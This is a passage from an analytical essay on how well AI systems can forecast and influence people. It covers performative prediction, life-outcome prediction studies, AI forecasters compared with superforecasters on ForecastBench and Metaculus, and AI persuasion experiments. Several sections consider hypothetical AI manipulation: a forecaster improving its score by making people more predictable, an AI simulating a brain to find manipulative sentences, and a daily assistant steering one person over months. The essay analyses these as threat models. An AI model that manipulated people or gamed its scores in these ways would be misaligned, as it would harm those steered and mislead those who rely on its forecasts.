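The same reasoning also supports Heninger and Johnson, though they don't mention this. If the goal is only to keep x within 0.01 of the fixed point, a controller whose measurements are accurate to 0.001 already does it, and one ten times as accurate gains nothing. Feedback reduces both the need for foresight and the benefit of having more of it. An AI would gain most where people can't yet control a system at all because they measure too rarely or respond too slowly. Chaos doesn't limit how much faster than people an AI could respond, but the AI would still need the sensors and the means of acting.

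## Forecasting and influencing people

A controller can hold the insect population steady with three numbers because the rule that governs it stays the same every year. Nobody knows such a rule for a voter, a company or a government. Forecasters also have few repeated cases of human events to learn from. A weather network can train on 58,000 snapshots of one atmosphere, but the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, most of them with parties and voters very unlike today's. People can also read a forecast and react to it.

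### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of such reactions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write θ for the forecast in use, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when people act on it, and ℓ for the error. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast of the outcomes that it produces itself:

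θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(Z; θ)].

Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more borrowers to default, and the extra interest causes more defaults. Say the actual default rate is 5 percent plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 5 percent, 7.5 percent of its borrowers default. If it then predicts 7.5 percent, 8.75 percent default. As the bank keeps updating its prediction to match the last result, both rates approach 10 percent, where the forecast is correct, but only because the bank acted on it.

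Perdomo and colleagues prove that such repeated updating settles if people react weakly enough to the forecast. In the bank's case, each percentage point in the forecast adds only half a point to the default rate, so the gap between forecast and outcome halves with each update. By contrast, if a traffic forecast of ten extra cars kept fifteen away, each new forecast would be further off than the last.

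A stable forecast can have a larger average error than an unstable one. If the bank judges its forecasts by the Brier score, halved so that 1 is the worst possible, the correct forecast of 10 percent has an average error of 0.09. A forecast of zero is wrong, but it leads to lower interest, so only 5 percent of borrowers default. Outcomes are then less uncertain, and the average error is only 0.05. So a forecaster with enough influence can improve its score by making people more predictable.

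### Predicting one person's life

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables from the child's birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The researchers then predicted these outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

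The organisers scored the 160 teams by

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²,

where y_i is the outcome for family i, ŷ_i the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. It is a measure of skill, with 0 for someone who always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11 percent smaller than the error from predicting the average. Complicated machine learning also did little better than a simple regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

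A few thousand families is a small sample, so later researchers turned to population registers, in which a government records everyone's jobs, income, addresses and medical visits. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a network called life2vec on the records of about six million Danes. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and reported an accuracy of about 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was also more accurate than the other methods they tested.

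Even at 78 percent accuracy, the network could be wrong about most of the deaths it predicts. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 people will die in the period, and that the network correctly classifies 78 percent of them and 78 percent of the survivors. It then flags 156 people who will die and 2,156 who won't, so only about one in fifteen of those it flags will die. An insurer with thousands of customers could use such forecasts, but a particular customer would learn little from them about her own future.

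### Chance or missing data

Researchers disagree about why so much remains unexplained. The average squared error of a prediction f(X) from data X has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The last term is what the forecaster failed to learn from the data, and a larger sample or a better method can reduce it. The term before it is the variation among people whose recorded data are identical. Statisticians call this the irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for that particular X. If a boy's grades improve because a neighbour helps him with his homework, adding a question about neighbours to the survey can remove some of that error.

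Missing data could explain the poor predictions, since surveys measure most things roughly and leave out friends, teachers and much else. Chance could also explain them, because some events, such as a car accident the following year, hadn't happened when the data was collected. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families from the study to find out what the predictions had missed. They found both kinds of cause and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

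The scores set only a lower bound on predictability, because a better dataset could raise them and no experiment can show that every possible measurement would fail. But the failure of 160 teams is good evidence that ordinary records and a clever algorithm are not enough. To do much better, an AI would need to collect different data, or check back often enough to learn about an accident after it happened.

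### How AI systems forecast events

Elections, wars and prices involve many people at once, and forecasters have a longer record of predicting them. In tournaments that began in 2011, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues identified a small group of forecasters who consistently did better than the rest, and called them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers's team found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

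The AI systems that now compete with them are mostly language models set up to follow a research procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the company Cassi AI's system, which works roughly as follows.

1. Break the question into smaller ones and write search queries for them.
2. Retrieve recent news and data, and discard what is old or irrelevant.
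3. Have several models make a forecast from the rest.
4. Have another model examine their reasoning and produce the final probability.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), he now thinks the models are close to the best people. He attributes this mostly to how much work a model can do, since it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also thinks personal judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long.

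To test such systems fairly, researchers need questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some earlier papers claimed that models forecast as well as people, but they tested the models on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on those results, partly because information about the outcomes can leak into the material a model searches.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting test that continually gets new questions, and their answers as they become known. According to Epoch AI, the test's dataset questions come automatically from databases, for example of share prices or armed conflicts, and the market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or post probabilities for them. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, expert forecasters did better than the best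 language model (p = 0.01).

ForecastBench reports accuracy as Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions in the spring of 2026, against 75.8 for the best AI. It translates these into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, again on the scale from 0 to 1. The figures fit the formula

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

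which gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 to someone who always says fifty-fifty.

By July 2026, AI systems had nearly caught up with human superforecasters. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, a company that sells AI forecasts, still ranks the superforecasters first that month, with an overall index of 69.3. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the difference between them and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind). Cassi also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

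A high p-value shows only that the data can't distinguish the two, which doesn't prove they are equally good. The superforecasters also last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute extrapolates from those to today's questions, and it admits that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, adds in *Not So Fast* that these people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work and update their forecasts together, and research by Tetlock and Mellers's project found that teams do better. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* points out that the benchmark compares one model with the median of a group of people.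 This favors the people, since such a median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it.

Good Judgment also examines whether the AI systems are forecasting or just repeating market prices. On market questions, a system may see the current price, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested this for the forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Of those with enough market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None did clearly better after Dominus adjusted for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

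This makes parity between the best people and the best machines on market questions less impressive, because a program that copied the market price would have done about as well. It also suggests that both are near the limit of what anyone can add to the price with public information. It doesn't show how much could be known beyond what the price reflects.

### Metaculus tournaments

In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. Outside developers and Metaculus itself entered 173 bots, which forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus then combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It picked the bots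 by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so it couldn't favour bots that happened to do well against the professionals.

On yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* by Wilson (2026), who works on the tournaments at Metaculus.

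| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won every tournament, but their lead in both 2026 tournaments was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935 in the summer). Individual professionals remained stronger than the bots, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

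On 5 September 2026, a bot became the first AI to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to the public. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to the Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants forecast the answers to questions that would be settled by September, including the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. They earned points for being close to the right answer and for how long they had been close. A developer in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars.

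The cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the professionals, because the people who enter aren't necessarily the best, and with many entrants the winner is more likely to have won by luck. Luck can also explain large betting profits. The newspaper reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but among many thousands of bettors, a few will have spectacular results without unusual skill.

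### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They reason that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, so people may already be close to the limit of accuracy. Chess programs could far surpass the best players because chess has no such limit close to human ability.

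The Metaculus results are consistent with this prediction, because the professionals as a team have not yet lost. The cup doesn't refute it either, since the entrants weren't a trained team. But the prediction looked much more likely to hold in the middle of 2025, when the bots trailed by 20 points, than it does now. The bots should level off around zero if people are near the limit, and move clearly ahead within a few tournaments if they aren't. Their small gain between spring and summer of 2026 fits both possibilities.

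AI forecasts can also be cheaper and faster than human ones. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Someone who has to make a thousand small decisions could use AI forecasts for all of them. So even if AI never becomes more accurate than the best human forecasters, it could replace the much worse guesses that most decisions now rely on.

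However, tournaments mostly test unconditional forecasts, which are of limited use for steering events. Someone choosing between plans needs to know what will happen if she follows each of them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions like these, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought that AI systems had not yet caught up with superforecasters on conditional questions.

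A conditional forecast can also be right and still mislead a planner. If a party usually wins office during recessions, its victory predicts a weak economy without causing one. To separate prediction from causation, a forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in who won, and there are hardly any in history. The institute has therefore started testing AI systems on a strategy game similar to Civilization, where a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Results from a game may not carry over to governments, but they could show how much harder causal questions are than ordinary forecasting questions for the same system.

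### Chaos in the brain

The tournaments cover events that result from many people's actions. To manipulate one person, an AI might simulate her brain, try thousands of sentences on the simulation, and then say the one that worked. AI Impacts argues that chaos makes this impossible. Some networks of neurons are chaotic, and errors in predicting them typically grow severalfold in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate simulation that physics allows would soon stop matching it. AI Impacts concludes that people are probably harder to manipulate than some accounts of superintelligence assume.

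This is a good argument against the perfect copy. But as with turbulence, you can't infer how soon the large-scale behaviour becomes unpredictable from how fast errors grow in the small parts. When you ask a colleague her name, you know what she will answer, even though nobody can predict which neurons will fire. AI Impacts also concedes that the parts of the brain that matter for a particular choice may not be chaotic, and that where they are, the statistics may still be predictable.

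It also points out that people already predict one another without simulating neurons, by imagining themselves in the other's place. It suggests that such rules of thumb may work better than a detailed brain model for predictions more than a second or so ahead, just as seasonal averages work better than a weather model for dates too far ahead for the model to forecast. This leaves open how good the rules of thumb can get. AI Impacts guesses that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low and proposes checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works. That would show what people have achieved so far, which is only a lower limit on what is possible.

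### Intelligence and long-term goals

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters more for short-term goals than for long-term ones. In AI Impacts' summary, detailed prediction is possible over short periods, so a cleverer agent can use it, but over long periods everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term tasks.

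AI Impacts objects that finding good rules of thumb and applying them well is itself difficult, so the best possible performance may still require a lot of intelligence. The Swedish data also have another explanation. If voters and company boards choose people partly for charm, the people they choose will be less clever on average than those selected by examinations, even if intelligence is just as useful in both kinds of job. And the data cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what happens well above it.

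The superforecasters' skill extended the useful range of a forecast from 60 to 300 days, which is some evidence against a strict version of the argument. But hardly anyone has tested forecasts over many years, because researchers don't want to wait decades for results. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, and adds that AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. No one has confirmed or refuted Barak and Edelman's claim for goals that take decades.

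### The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) sets out their argument in steps, shortened here:

1. A machine can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and mind in software.
2. The emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and mind behave.
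3. They are a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems in this way.
4. So a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.

The third step matters most for forecasting people, because it would apply to societies as well as to brains. Landgrebe and Smith support it by pointing out that complex systems depend on more of their history than the last step or two, and that they are non-ergodic, which means that averages over time or over many cases lose information about them.

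A simple bet shows what non-ergodic means. Each round, a coin toss raises your money by 50 percent or cuts it by 40 percent. The average over a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses a tenth of it every two rounds. The crowd's average is a bad forecast for one player. Yet anyone can calculate the exact probability of every result, so being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a system impossible to model. A long memory doesn't either, since language models routinely use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one.

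Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects more generally that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the known types of model fail, without proving that no other type is possible. He also thinks they demand too much of a model when they write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks. He answers that people don't make exact predictions either. A self-driving car, for instance, has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof of its safety. He also doubts the first step of their argument, because a machine could produce intelligent behaviour without copying how a brain does it.

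The forecasting bots' results support Rapaport. The bots have no model of any voter's brain, yet they nearly match professionals at predicting what large numbers of people will do. Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they say that some human behaviour has no stable distribution from which to draw training examples. Forecasters who rely on historical frequencies have this problem when something new happens. Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year.

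### Persuading people on average

Someone who wants to influence people may need only a predictable average effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

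The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters, and most could win substantial cash prizes. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved opinions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
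| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

None of this required forecasting how any one person would respond. Suppose the AI moves people by 13 points on average, and the effect has a standard deviation of 25 points across people. A forecast of 13 points for one person will often be badly wrong, but the average for 1,000 people who respond independently has a standard error of 25/√1000, or about 0.8 points, for the same reason that gas pressure is steady. The AI also doesn't seem to have won by understanding each person more deeply. When Hackenburg and colleagues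 limited it to messages as short as the coached debaters' and sent as slowly, its lead over them disappeared.

The averages also include many failures. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 52 percent still did not support it after talking to the AI. Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

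An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close referendum if an AI talked to millions of people. But the participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have to get people to talk to its AI for that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that reaching people may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. If opponents also used AI, the better persuader would gain much less.

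The experiments don't show that an AI could control one person over time. Each conversation had a single fixed aim, and nobody tried to lead a participant through a series of decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect. The persuaders were also strangers, and a friend or doctor who disagrees with them may have more influence. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against her own interests. Persuading someone to give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is a weak test of that prediction.

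To steer one person for months, an AI would have to meet the requirements of any feedback controller. An assistant that someone consults every day about work, money and family would come much closer to meeting them than a stranger in a survey. But it would have only the information that person chose to share, and they could close the program or ask someone else.
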